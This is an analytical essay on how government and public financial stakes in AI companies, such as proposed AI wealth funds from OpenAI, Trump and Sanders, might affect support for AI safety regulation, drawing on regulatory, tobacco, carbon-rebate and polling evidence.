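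A government usually taxes company profits, so it loses revenue when its rules reduce them. It loses more if it also owns shares in the company. If it taxes profits at 21%, it loses 21 cents for every dollar of profit that a rule removes. If it also owns a tenth of the company, it loses a tenth of the remaining 79 cents, for a total loss of 28.9 cents. The shares therefore add to an existing conflict of interest. They may also make the conflict harder to ignore, since officials can watch the share price react to each announcement.

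Most of the evidence on how regulators treat public bodies concerns services that governments run themselves. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) studied American power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Private companies and public agencies do the same work in these fields and must follow the same rules on clean air and safe drinking water.

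They expected public agencies to break the rules more often than private companies do. A private company can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility needs politicians to approve higher charges. Regulators also have less power over an agency. A fine takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, nobody will believe a threat to close a town's only water supplier, and an agency's political allies may get a penalty overturned.

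The results matched these expectations. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking clean air rules and 20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations, according to the Acton Institute's *Who protects us from government polluters*. Public water utilities failed to test their water or report the results about 0.18 more times a year than similar private ones, compared with an average of 0.69 for all utilities. When public agencies broke the rules, regulators were less likely to punish them severely.

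Davies and Probst likewise report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies are more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act. But Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can cause problems such as a loss of accountability. He suggested in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that stronger incentives and more help with compliance could also work.

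Regulators' leniency toward public power plants probably had more to do with politics than with protecting the state's investment. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public plants, while federal and state agencies enforced the law, so the regulator usually had no money at stake. Konisky and Teodoro describe one case in which the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, wanted to build a dam despite the Endangered Species Act. It lost in court, then won an exemption through legislation.

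A company should be easier to punish when the state owns a minority of its shares than when the state owns all of them. If regulators fine the company $100 million and the state owns a tenth, the state loses $10 million as a shareholder but collects the whole fine. If the state owns the whole company, the fine only moves public money from one account to another.

Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003) studied how local authorities in China enforced pollution charges on companies, including state-owned ones that operated for profit. They found that state-owned companies had more bargaining power than private ones, which is closer to what critics of public shareholding fear. But companies in financial trouble also had more bargaining power, so regulators may have been protecting jobs as well as the state's property.

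State ownership can also make a company behave better, because a government that wants cleaner air can pressure its own companies. *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* found lower sulphur dioxide emissions where state-owned companies were more dominant, but only in some Chinese provinces. A government that mainly wants income from its shares, however, has a reason to regulate the company gently.

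### Tobacco money and continued sales

A government can depend on an industry's success without owning any of it. American states depend on tobacco in this way because their settlement payments from tobacco companies rise and fall with national cigarette sales. A rule that made cigarettes more expensive to produce without reducing sales would hurt tobacco shareholders but would not reduce the states' payments. A successful campaign to help people stop smoking would hurt both the shareholders and the states.

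A state loses much less settlement money if it bans smoking alone than if every state does, because the payments depend on national cigarette sales. Suppose a state receives 2% of the settlement money, or $150 million a year, and its residents buy 2% of the country's cigarettes. If its own smoking ban cuts sales there by 10%, national sales fall by 0.2% and the state loses $300,000 (an exposure of 0.002). If every state passes the same ban, national sales fall by 10% and the state loses $15 million (an exposure of 0.1).

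States therefore have a much stronger financial reason to worry about a national rule than about one of their own. But they also tax cigarettes, and a state ban would reduce that revenue in proportion to in-state sales. Researchers could test whether money affected states' decisions by comparing how state officials responded to federal tobacco rules and to similar proposals in their own legislatures.

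Governments that sold bonds backed by future settlement payments reduced their dependence on cigarette sales. If only those payments back the bonds, the government already has its cash and investors bear the risk that people will smoke less, so the investors have a reason to want cigarettes to keep selling.

### Owning the whole market

Someone who owns shares in every company also bears the harm that one company does to the others. Suppose a rule requiring a safety test would cost one company $1 billion and spare other companies an expected $3 billion in losses. An investor who owns shares only in the first company would lose from the rule. A fund that owns 1% of every company would lose $10 million on the first company and gain an expected $30 million on the rest. The fund would have an expected net gain of $20 million, so its exposure to the rule is negative.

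More generally, if a fund owns a fraction *a* of the regulated company and a fraction *b* of every other company, it gains from the rule when

*b* × harm avoided to other companies > *a* × cost to the regulated company.

A larger stake in one company can reverse the result. If the fund owned 10% of the regulated company and still owned 1% of the others, it would lose $100 million and gain $30 million. The rule would have to prevent more than $10 billion of harm to other companies for the fund to gain overall. A government that wants its shareholding to encourage careful regulation should therefore prefer a broad index to a large stake in one industry. Even a broad index can be concentrated if a few companies make up much of the market's value.

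Owning the whole market still doesn't give an investor a financial reason to prevent harm to households. If $600 million of the $3 billion in harm would fall on other listed companies and the rest on households, the fund that owns 1% of everything would gain $6 million from the rule and lose $10 million. People with savings in the fund might still want the rule because they belong to those households, but it would lower the fund's returns.

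Even when a safety rule would benefit index investors, they may have little influence over what companies do about it, because most leave their shareholder votes to the firm that manages the fund. *Investing in influence* found that after an investment firm bought a large stake in an American company, the company's political donations became much more similar to the investment firm's own. This happened even when the firm bought the shares only because the company had joined an index. Fund managers therefore seem able to influence the companies they hold, but the donations followed the managers' politics, which may not match the interests of the people whose money they invest.

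## Proposals to give the public a share of AI companies' profits

The top 10% of Americans own 93% of the country's shares, according to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Most people would therefore gain little directly if AI companies became very profitable. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each backed a way of giving the public a stake. None of their plans had become law by early December.

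One plan could pay each American about $6 a year, and another more than $1,000. The plans also differ in how much a safety rule would reduce the payment.

### From a wealth fund to half of every company

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made an early proposal in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. Altman thought that people who owned shares would want the companies to succeed, and that a tax on profits would not align their interests with the companies' in the same way.

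If companies paid such a tax by issuing new shares and the fund kept them all, its stake would grow slowly. The fund would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of each company after n years, or about 5% after two years, 22% after ten and just over half after 28.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in the paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in both AI companies and other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify where the fund would get its money. On its 2026 web page of the same title, the company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

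A more concrete offer emerged in the summer, when the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. He wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's. The OpenAI stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The Decoder reported that the talks were still "conceptual" after more than a year and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

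Trump had already said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Vice President JD Vance also signalled support. But a government stake doesn't necessarily pay people directly. The United States already owns shares in several private companies, and the income goes back to the government without any set use, according to an article in Fortune (2026). If Congress treated AI shares the same way, Americans would own part of the industry only indirectly, through the government.

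Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the business. Companies that also have other businesses would have to split off the AI part first.

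Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would create an AI sovereign wealth fund worth about $7 trillion that would pay out 5% a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

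In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders presents the idea as one the industry already endorses. OpenAI has proposed a wealth fund, Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, and Elon Musk wants the government to send out cheques. But supporting a fund is different from handing over half of your company. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said that OpenAI's Sam Altman was "not enthusiastic" when they discussed the plan.

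Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has also proposed an AI dividend. He sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models, so a politician can support both a dividend and regulation. It is less certain whether people who receive a dividend would also support regulation.

### What each American would receive

The yearly payment is

value of the public's shares × payout rate ÷ number of recipients.

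The Sanders plan would pay each person about $1,030 a year ($7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ about 340 million people). A rule that cut payouts by 10% would cost each person about $103 a year.

The reported 5% plan has no published payout rate. The table below uses a payout rate of 5% a year for every plan to make them comparable, with the assumption that all the money goes to residents. The second row is for five hypothetical developers, each worth as much as OpenAI.

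| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payment per person | Loss if a rule cuts payouts by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6.26 | $0.63 |
| 5% of five companies of OpenAI's size | $213 billion | $31 | $3.13 |
| 5% of every company in the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $103 | $10.30 |
| 50% of every company in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $1,030 | $103 |

Exposure to the rule is 0.1 in every row, but the loss ranges from less than $1 to more than $100. If the resident in the earlier example, for whom a safety test was worth $80 a year, considered only her self-interest, then under the Sanders plan she should oppose a test that cut her payment by 10%. Under any of the other plans, she should support it.

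Only an exceptionally costly rule would cause a 10% cut, though. The companies in the Sanders bill are worth about $14 trillion in total, so the rule would have to destroy $1.4 trillion of value, well over OpenAI's entire valuation of $852 billion. If regulators closed OpenAI, the fund would lose half of that valuation, or $426 billion, and each American's payment would drop by about $63 a year. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because OpenAI's customers would go to its competitors, and the fund would own half of those as well.

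The small payments are another problem for the 5% plan. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the plan is a bad deal because either the promised wealth is hype or the fund would be far too small to cover the damage from AI. The arithmetic supports the second objection. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, its 5% would pay each person only about $63 a year, which wouldn't go far for someone who had lost a job to AI.

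How people receive the stake could affect how large it seems. The government might put shares into "Trump accounts", investment accounts that Congress created for children, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Spread evenly across the population, 5% of OpenAI would come to about $125 of shares per person. A 10% fall in the share price would take $12.50 off each person's balance. That would be far easier to notice than the equivalent loss for someone receiving 5% of the shares' value each year, whose annual payment would fall by about 63 cents.

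### Where the cash would come from

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the yearly payout is 5% of the fund's average market value, so anyone relying on it would bear part of the loss if AI companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, and Sanders's office says that in such a case "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government".

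The loss would also come quickly, because the fund would average its month-end values over a single year, whereas Alaska's old formula averaged earnings over five. If a new rule cut share prices by 10% halfway through the year, that year's average would fall by 5% and payments by about $51. A year later, payments would be down by the full $103.

It is less clear how the fund would get $350 billion a year in cash. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends. Because private shareholders would be entitled to as much as the public, covering the whole payout would take $700 billion in dividends a year, or 5% of the companies' value. Fast-growing companies usually pay little or nothing in dividends and reinvest what they earn, and some AI developers have no profits to distribute.

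The fund's managers could use their votes to demand larger dividends. That might slow AI development, since companies can't spend money on chips if they have paid it to shareholders. But seeking dividends would also give the managers a reason to want profitable products released soon, including ones that a safety regulator would rather delay.

The bill only authorises spending, so Congress would still have to approve each year's payout, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. A resident could therefore receive $1,030 or nothing from a fund of the same size. Similar discretion has affected how much Alaskans receive since 2016.

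If Congress spent the money on services, a 10% fall would leave the budget $35 billion short. Few voters would connect a longer wait for housing with an AI safety rule, but members of Congress would know what caused the shortfall.

### Would a stake make people like AI?

Trump expects Americans to view AI more favourably if they share in the industry's success. "They're gonna like it better", he told reporters in June. Some industry leaders also think that sharing profits would improve AI's image, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump was also worried about his own supporters, many of whom distrust AI companies and fear losing their jobs. By October he was also urging companies to pay "dividends" around data centres.

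These findings don't show how a share of AI profits would affect support for safety rules. A stake in AI could make people more hopeful about the technology without making them more tolerant of unsafe models or less supportive of government testing. Similarly, most Pennsylvanians and Texans who supported shale gas could also be willing to pay for protection from its risks. In the share-ownership experiments, small stakes shifted people's politics, but researchers didn't ask them about restrictions on the companies they owned.

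Sanders expects public ownership of AI companies to have the opposite effect from the one its industry supporters hope for. He wants Americans to have "the ability to slow" AI down, though under his plan doing so would cost them money. If a slowdown cut AI share prices by 30%, each person would lose about $309 a year, and a family of four about $1,236.

That could still be a good deal for many workers. Someone who earns $60,000 would come out ahead on average if slower development cut her yearly chance of losing a year's pay by more than 0.515 percentage points, since 0.00515 × $60,000 = $309. Fear for jobs gives Alaskans another reason besides the dividend to protect the oil industry, but it gives many people a reason to restrain AI companies. Evidence from an oil state may therefore overstate how much an AI dividend would make recipients want to protect the industry.

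Retired people have no job to lose, so they might give the payment more weight. They would also have more time than most people to write to Congress about it, as the history of Social Security suggests.

### A regulator that owns shares

The more common objection is that the government might hesitate to restrict companies it partly owns. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have all raised it. Axios wrote that a 5% stake would give the government "a vested interest" in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The government has already faced such a decision. Tom's Hardware noted that it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days before news of the offer.

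If the talks had already lasted more than a year, as The Decoder reported, the delay cannot have prompted them, although it may have given OpenAI a reason to press harder.

The Treasury already gains 21 cents from each extra dollar of an AI company's profit through the 21% tax on company profits. Owning 5% of the company would raise that to about 25 cents, and owning half would raise it to 60.5 cents. Considering only the government's financial interest, the objection is fairly weak against the 5% stake and much stronger against the 50% one.

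If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, the government's 5% stake would lose $852 million, or about $2.50 for each American. To save that amount, a president is unlikely to allow the release of a model that officials think could help someone build a bioweapon. The greater danger may be that a president who had promised voters a share of the AI boom would not want to be the one who ended it, regardless of how much the Treasury stood to lose.

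The companies could have their own reasons to give shares away. Ethan Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. Giving up 5% would cost OpenAI's other owners $42.6 billion, which would be a reasonable price for insurance against regulation. A rule that halved the company's value would wipe out $426 billion, so the owners would roughly break even if the gift made such a rule ten percentage points less likely.

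This shows that the motive would be rational, but it doesn't show that Altman has it. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* listed other possible motives, including winning over the public, pleasing Trump and securing government contracts. Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains, and he proposed something similar in 2021, when OpenAI had much less regulation to fear.

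### Can votes and independent managers solve the problem?

Supporters of public ownership have a good answer for the 50% plan, which is that an owner can control a company from inside. The shares would carry votes, and the Treasury would get half of every class of share, so a founder could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a decision but could not force one through if every other shareholder voted against it. Other shareholders rarely all agree, so the fund would usually get its way.

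Company directors normally have to look after the company and its shareholders. Under the bill, the fund's directors could put public safety first "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". They could vote to postpone a model they thought dangerous, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Before a regulator could do the same, it would have to write a rule, take comments and perhaps defend the rule in court.

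The 5% plan would give the government a financial interest in the company but almost no control over it as a shareholder. A 5% shareholder can ask difficult questions at the annual meeting, but the other shareholders can outvote it. The government could still use its ordinary legal powers over the company.

Safety laws would still be needed even if the public fund controlled every AI company. The Sanders bill forbids the fund's managers from using their votes to coordinate how competing companies behave, which protects consumers from a government-run cartel. But if one developer delays a model for safety tests, its competitors can release theirs first, and the ban on coordination could stop the managers from asking all of them to wait. A law that applied to every developer would avoid that problem.

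Separating the managers from the regulators could reduce the conflict of interest. The bill assigns management to a seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party. Members could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, if the courts upheld that limit.

The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes one seat as going to someone with AI safety expertise. The bill itself is less reassuring about safety. It requires experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI, so a former sales director at an AI company could qualify after two years elsewhere.

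An independent commission could not remove the conflict of interest in Congress, which would both write AI law and spend the fund's money. Legislators who had used $350 billion a year to pay for health care would be in much the same position as those who rely on gambling taxes. Even if they owned no shares and had no contact with the commission, they would see that a strict safety law might shrink their budget. State legislatures would have less to lose, because the money would go to the federal government.

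Congress could reduce its own incentive to protect AI companies' profits by paying the public's share directly to residents under a fixed formula. That would shift more of the financial stake in those profits from legislators to voters. Safety laws would probably then be easier to pass, because legislators would almost certainly follow the fund more closely than voters would.

Another reply is that public ownership would bring more scrutiny. People may follow an industry more closely once they own part of it, and journalists have a better claim to information about a company their readers partly own. The Sanders bill would help by requiring the commission to publish all its votes every quarter. But public scrutiny doesn't guarantee strict regulation. American regulators were more lenient with publicly owned power plants than with private ones, even though people knew about the public plants.

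The opposite fear is that the government would interfere too much. A critic quoted in another Fortune (2026) article saw danger as the government "assumes direct ownership and control". A president who could influence half the votes in every large AI company might use them to favour allies or shape chatbots' answers about politics. Safety advocates also have reason to worry, because the government could use its votes to speed up the release of a dangerous model as well as to delay it.

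### Profits, computing or the whole economy

A payment can depend on AI companies in several ways, and the choice determines which rules would threaten it.

A share of profits is the most obvious design, but it would pay nothing while a company was losing money, even if the company's shares were worth a great deal. A levy on AI would charge for each unit of use, such as an hour of computing or a million words of output, so the government would collect revenue even from companies that made a loss. A diversified fund would use money from AI to buy shares across the whole economy.

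The table compares two policies. The first is a safety test that costs AI companies 10% of their value but leaves AI use unchanged, and the second is a cap on computing that cuts AI use by 30%. The table assumes that a fifth of the diversified fund is invested in AI.

| What the payment depends on | Effect of the safety test | Effect of the computing cap |
|---|---|---|
| AI share prices | Falls by 10% | Uncertain, because scarcity could raise prices and profits |
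| A levy on each unit of use | No change | Falls by 30% |
| A diversified fund | Falls by 2%, before any gain to other companies | Uncertain, and may depend more on firms that use AI |

A levy that raised $100 billion a year would pay each American $294. The safety test would cost recipients nothing, but the cap would cost them $88 each. Campaigners for safety tests should therefore prefer a levy to a share of AI companies, though a levy may be the worse option for those who want limits on computing.

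A levy also gives recipients a reason to want higher charges on AI. If Congress doubled the rate and use dropped by 20%, the payment would rise from $294 to 2 × 0.8 × $294, or $470. Some people might support the levy for the money and others because it slowed AI down. The two groups would disagree if the government raised the rate so far that revenue began to shrink.

Of the three, a diversified fund is the best way to pay people without giving them much reason to fear safety rules. If the fund paid $1,030 a year, the safety test in the table would cost each person about $21. Alaska's fund works this way. A fund that kept the 5% of shares that Altman wants developers to contribute would make yearly payments like Alaska's, but its investments would not be diversified. OpenAI's April proposal, with its "diversified, long-term assets", was closer to Alaska's fund.

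To diversify, however, the fund would have to sell AI shares and lose the votes attached to them. Sanders wants the public to keep half the votes, so his fund would have to remain concentrated in AI, and its payments would rise and fall with the industry. OpenAI's version would protect the payments better but give the public much less say.

Congress could avoid some of this trade-off by keeping the shares and setting the payment several years in advance. If the law promised $500 a person until 2032, regardless of share prices, a new test proposed by regulators in 2029 would not affect anyone's payment. The government would have to cover any shortfall, so the Treasury would take on part of the risk. This might reduce the effect on public opinion, but it would worsen the government's conflict of interest.

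### What carbon rebates suggest about a levy

Economists have long hoped that returning carbon tax revenue to households would make the tax popular. From 2019, Canada's federal government charged for carbon emissions in provinces without a suitable system of their own and returned most of the money to households there. Switzerland returns part of the revenue from its carbon levy as a discount on health insurance bills.

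Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) examined both programmes in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*. They surveyed the same people in Canada five times, before, during and after the introduction of the tax, and also surveyed a large sample of Swiss residents. Many people did not know that they received a rebate, and those who knew tended to underestimate its size.

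Such mistakes can lead people to misjudge whether they gain or lose from a policy. A household that pays $700 a year in carbon charges and receives a $900 rebate gains $200, but if its members believe the rebate is only $500, they will think they are losing $200.

Mildenberger and colleagues corrected some people's mistaken beliefs about how much they received in rebates. This modestly raised support for the tax in Switzerland but not in Canada, where it may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. People's opinions of the rebates followed their party more closely than their financial interests, much as Sears and Funk would have predicted.

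Canada's carbon rebate did not win enough support to save the carbon tax. The government ended the consumer carbon charge in 2025, and the rebates stopped with it. Many households had been receiving more in rebates than they paid in direct charges, so they stood to lose the whole rebate and end up with less money overall.

An AI dividend funded by a levy could easily have the same problem. If it arrived as a tax credit or a discount on another bill, many people would fail to notice it, and it would win little support for either the levy or the AI industry. A separate payment with a clear name, like Alaska's, would be easier to notice. The Canadian experiment suggests that even then, telling people the exact amount might not persuade those who dislike the party that introduced it.

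An AI levy might face less opposition than a carbon tax, for two reasons. A charge on computing would fall first on companies, and many people who use free chatbots would never see it, whereas drivers see the price of petrol every week. The parties also haven't taken fixed positions on sharing AI wealth, which Trump and Sanders have both promoted. That could change as soon as one party passed a dividend and sent it out under its leader's name.

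The carbon results concern support for a tax, so they do not directly show how people receiving AI dividends would view a safety test. They do make it less convincing that recipients would oppose such tests to protect their dividends. Canadians who gained from the rebate could protect it simply by supporting the tax that paid for it, yet the rebate did little to make them do so. Defending AI companies against a safety test for the sake of a dividend would take several more steps of reasoning, which few people are likely to go through unprompted, although an industry campaign could explain the connection to them.

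## Whether people who benefit from AI want weaker safety rules

No American yet receives a national AI dividend, so today's polls measure opinion before any such payment could influence it. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The share who said "too little" was 77% among Democrats, 53% among Republicans and 43% among the small group who expected AI to be very good for the country.

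Other pollsters have asked people to choose between regulation and something else they value. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. A majority did, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

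A year earlier, 62% of voters had told the same firm that they wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules (Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*). The words "safe and fair" probably made strict rules more appealing, but a plainer question produced much the same result. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that, of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

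Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same preference in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey used a conjoint design, like Knauf's wind-farm survey. People chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory plans, and they picked plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. The gap appeared in every country, although in China it could be due to chance.

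In all these questions, the downside of regulation is harm to innovation or to the country's position in the world. A voter can choose safety over beating China without giving up any of her own income, so the polls can't show how much support would remain if a rule reduced her income.

### Safety rules, taxes, jobs and data centres

"Regulating AI" covers many policies, and a benefit from AI might affect people's views of each one differently. If a resident receives a dividend from a tax on AI companies' profits, a compulsory safety test might slightly reduce her payment by delaying a profitable product, while a higher tax rate could increase it. Retraining people who lose their jobs to AI would cost her nothing unless Congress took the money from the same tax. A limit on data centres could cost her a lot if it held back the whole industry, but it might keep her electricity bill down.

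Support for one of these policies is therefore poor evidence of support for another. According to Kornbluh and Rodney's *Milken-Harris Poll* (2026), 80% of Americans want programmes to prepare workers for AI. Some of them may want the programmes because they expect AI to advance quickly with few restrictions.

Opinion on data centres can also change while opinion on regulation stays about the same. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its survey in June and July 2026, mostly with the same people, opposition to new data centres nearby had risen from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI had gone from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Winning over a data centre's neighbours might likewise leave their views on safety rules unchanged.

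### People who already use AI

So far, most people have benefited from AI by using it rather than by receiving money from it. Rutgers found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Like smokers, these users are the industry's customers, and a strict enough rule could take away something they value.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey grouped people by their AI use in the past month: non-users, light users, and heavy users, who had used it "many times" or "almost every day".

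| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI will be good for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy AI users were somewhat less likely than non-users to want more regulation, but they were also less likely to think there was too much. More of them were content with the present amount. They were three times as likely as non-users to think AI would be good for the country, but just as pessimistic about its effects on jobs and privacy.

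The eight-point gap between heavy users and non-users in support for more regulation could be due to chance, since it compares only 483 heavy users with 253 non-users. Heavy users were also the least supportive of more regulation in the spring, but that is weak confirmation because mostly the same people answered both times.

Even a reliable gap might be due to selection, because people who distrust AI are less likely to use it. In the Annenberg data, 1,241 people answered both surveys. Between the two, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share not using it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Researchers could check whether people who stopped using AI became more supportive of regulation, which would be better than comparing different people. However, some may have stopped because they had already turned against AI.

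The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) shows a much wider divide. Among the 18% who used AI several times a day, 44% trusted the heads of AI companies, 34% trusted Congress, and two-thirds supported a local data centre. In the Annenberg survey, only 17% of heavy users supported a local data centre.

Annenberg's heavy users are a broader group, about 34% of adults, but that can't fully explain the difference. If two-thirds of the most frequent users, who make up 18% of adults, supported a data centre, then support among all heavy users would be at least 0.18 × 0.67 ÷ 0.34, or about 35%, even if no other heavy users supported one. Differences in the questions or samples must account for the rest, so relying only on the survey with the more dramatic result would be unwise.

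*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offers some evidence about an actual restriction, though an unusual one. It covers attitudes toward banning or discouraging AI that has experiences of its own, as people and animals do. Members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to such restrictions. Among AI researchers, whose careers depend on the field, heavier use was associated only with more support for developers trying to build such systems. Someone could oppose these restrictions and still want every new model tested for dangerous abilities.

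There is less evidence about people who make money from AI. The Annenberg centre reports its results by party, age and use, but not by share ownership or employer. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation rose with income and education. Richer people own most of the shares, so one might expect support to fall with income if owning shares made people hostile to regulation. But people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than everyone else did. Some of them may be protecting their investments, while others may use AI at work or feel better able to cope with its effects.

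### The ChatGPT experiment

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly choosing whom to encourage to use AI. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving a rude email about a dispute at work, assessing two opposing texts about basic income, and answering questions on a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to, then asked everyone about AI.

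| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Agreed, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% |

Using ChatGPT improved people's attitudes toward AI and left their fear of losing their jobs about the same, although Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that both would get worse. Support for government limits on AI fell by 8.3 percentage points, but given the margin of error, the true drop could be from about 2 to 14 points. Most people in both groups still wanted limits.

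One explanation is that people who had found ChatGPT useful didn't want the government to take it away. Another is that they now thought AI was less dangerous and saw less need for limits. The ten-point drop in the share who considered AI a threat to humanity supports the second explanation. So do the comments people wrote at the end, where ChatGPT users wrote slightly more about what AI could not do. Using a chatbot for everyday tasks, such as editing an email, may make it harder to imagine AI threatening humanity.

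A dividend would give people a reason to protect AI companies' profits but no information about how dangerous the companies' products are. If ChatGPT reduced support for limits by making AI seem safer, we can infer little from the experiment about how a dividend would affect that support.

Using ChatGPT did not turn people against government in general. Support for state-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for help for the unemployed rose by less, and the statistical evidence for those increases is weaker. In the abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia mention only "activating" policies, which help people get back to work. They attribute the change to sociotropic concern, meaning that participants who expected to do well from AI may have worried about those who wouldn't.

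This is early evidence about an unusual group. Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, at a time when 82% of the 34,211 Britons polled by YouGov had never used ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the participants were men and nearly four-fifths had degrees. They answered immediately after the tasks, so the effect may have faded within days. The question about limiting "some forms of AI" didn't mention safety tests, which would still let people use any model that passed.

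A much larger trial could show whether the result holds. Cao et al. (2024), in *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan for a trial of 12,000 people in Latin America that would give AI tools to randomly chosen participants and track political opinions for several weeks. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026, and its registration lists no results yet.

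### Hearing about AI's benefits

Politicians can promise that AI will make a country richer long before anyone receives a payment. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such promises on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or no statement.

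Among respondents given no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. An optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points, more than twice as large a change.

"Intervene" could mean anything from retraining to a ban. Participants also chose from a list of nine policies. The optimistic statement did not reduce support for constraining big technology companies, a category that included stronger rules on AI. If anything, all three statements raised it slightly. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected policy views.

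The optimistic statement did lower the share of people willing to sign a petition about AI by three percentage points, mainly because fewer were willing to sign one to protect workers. But the balanced statement lowered it by about as much, so any mention of benefits or uncertainty may have been enough to reduce signing.

The gains promised in these statements were for the economy, not the reader. Battiston and colleagues cite a more personal experiment by Anelli and others, in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A personal stake can therefore influence views on restrictions, at least when the stake is a job.

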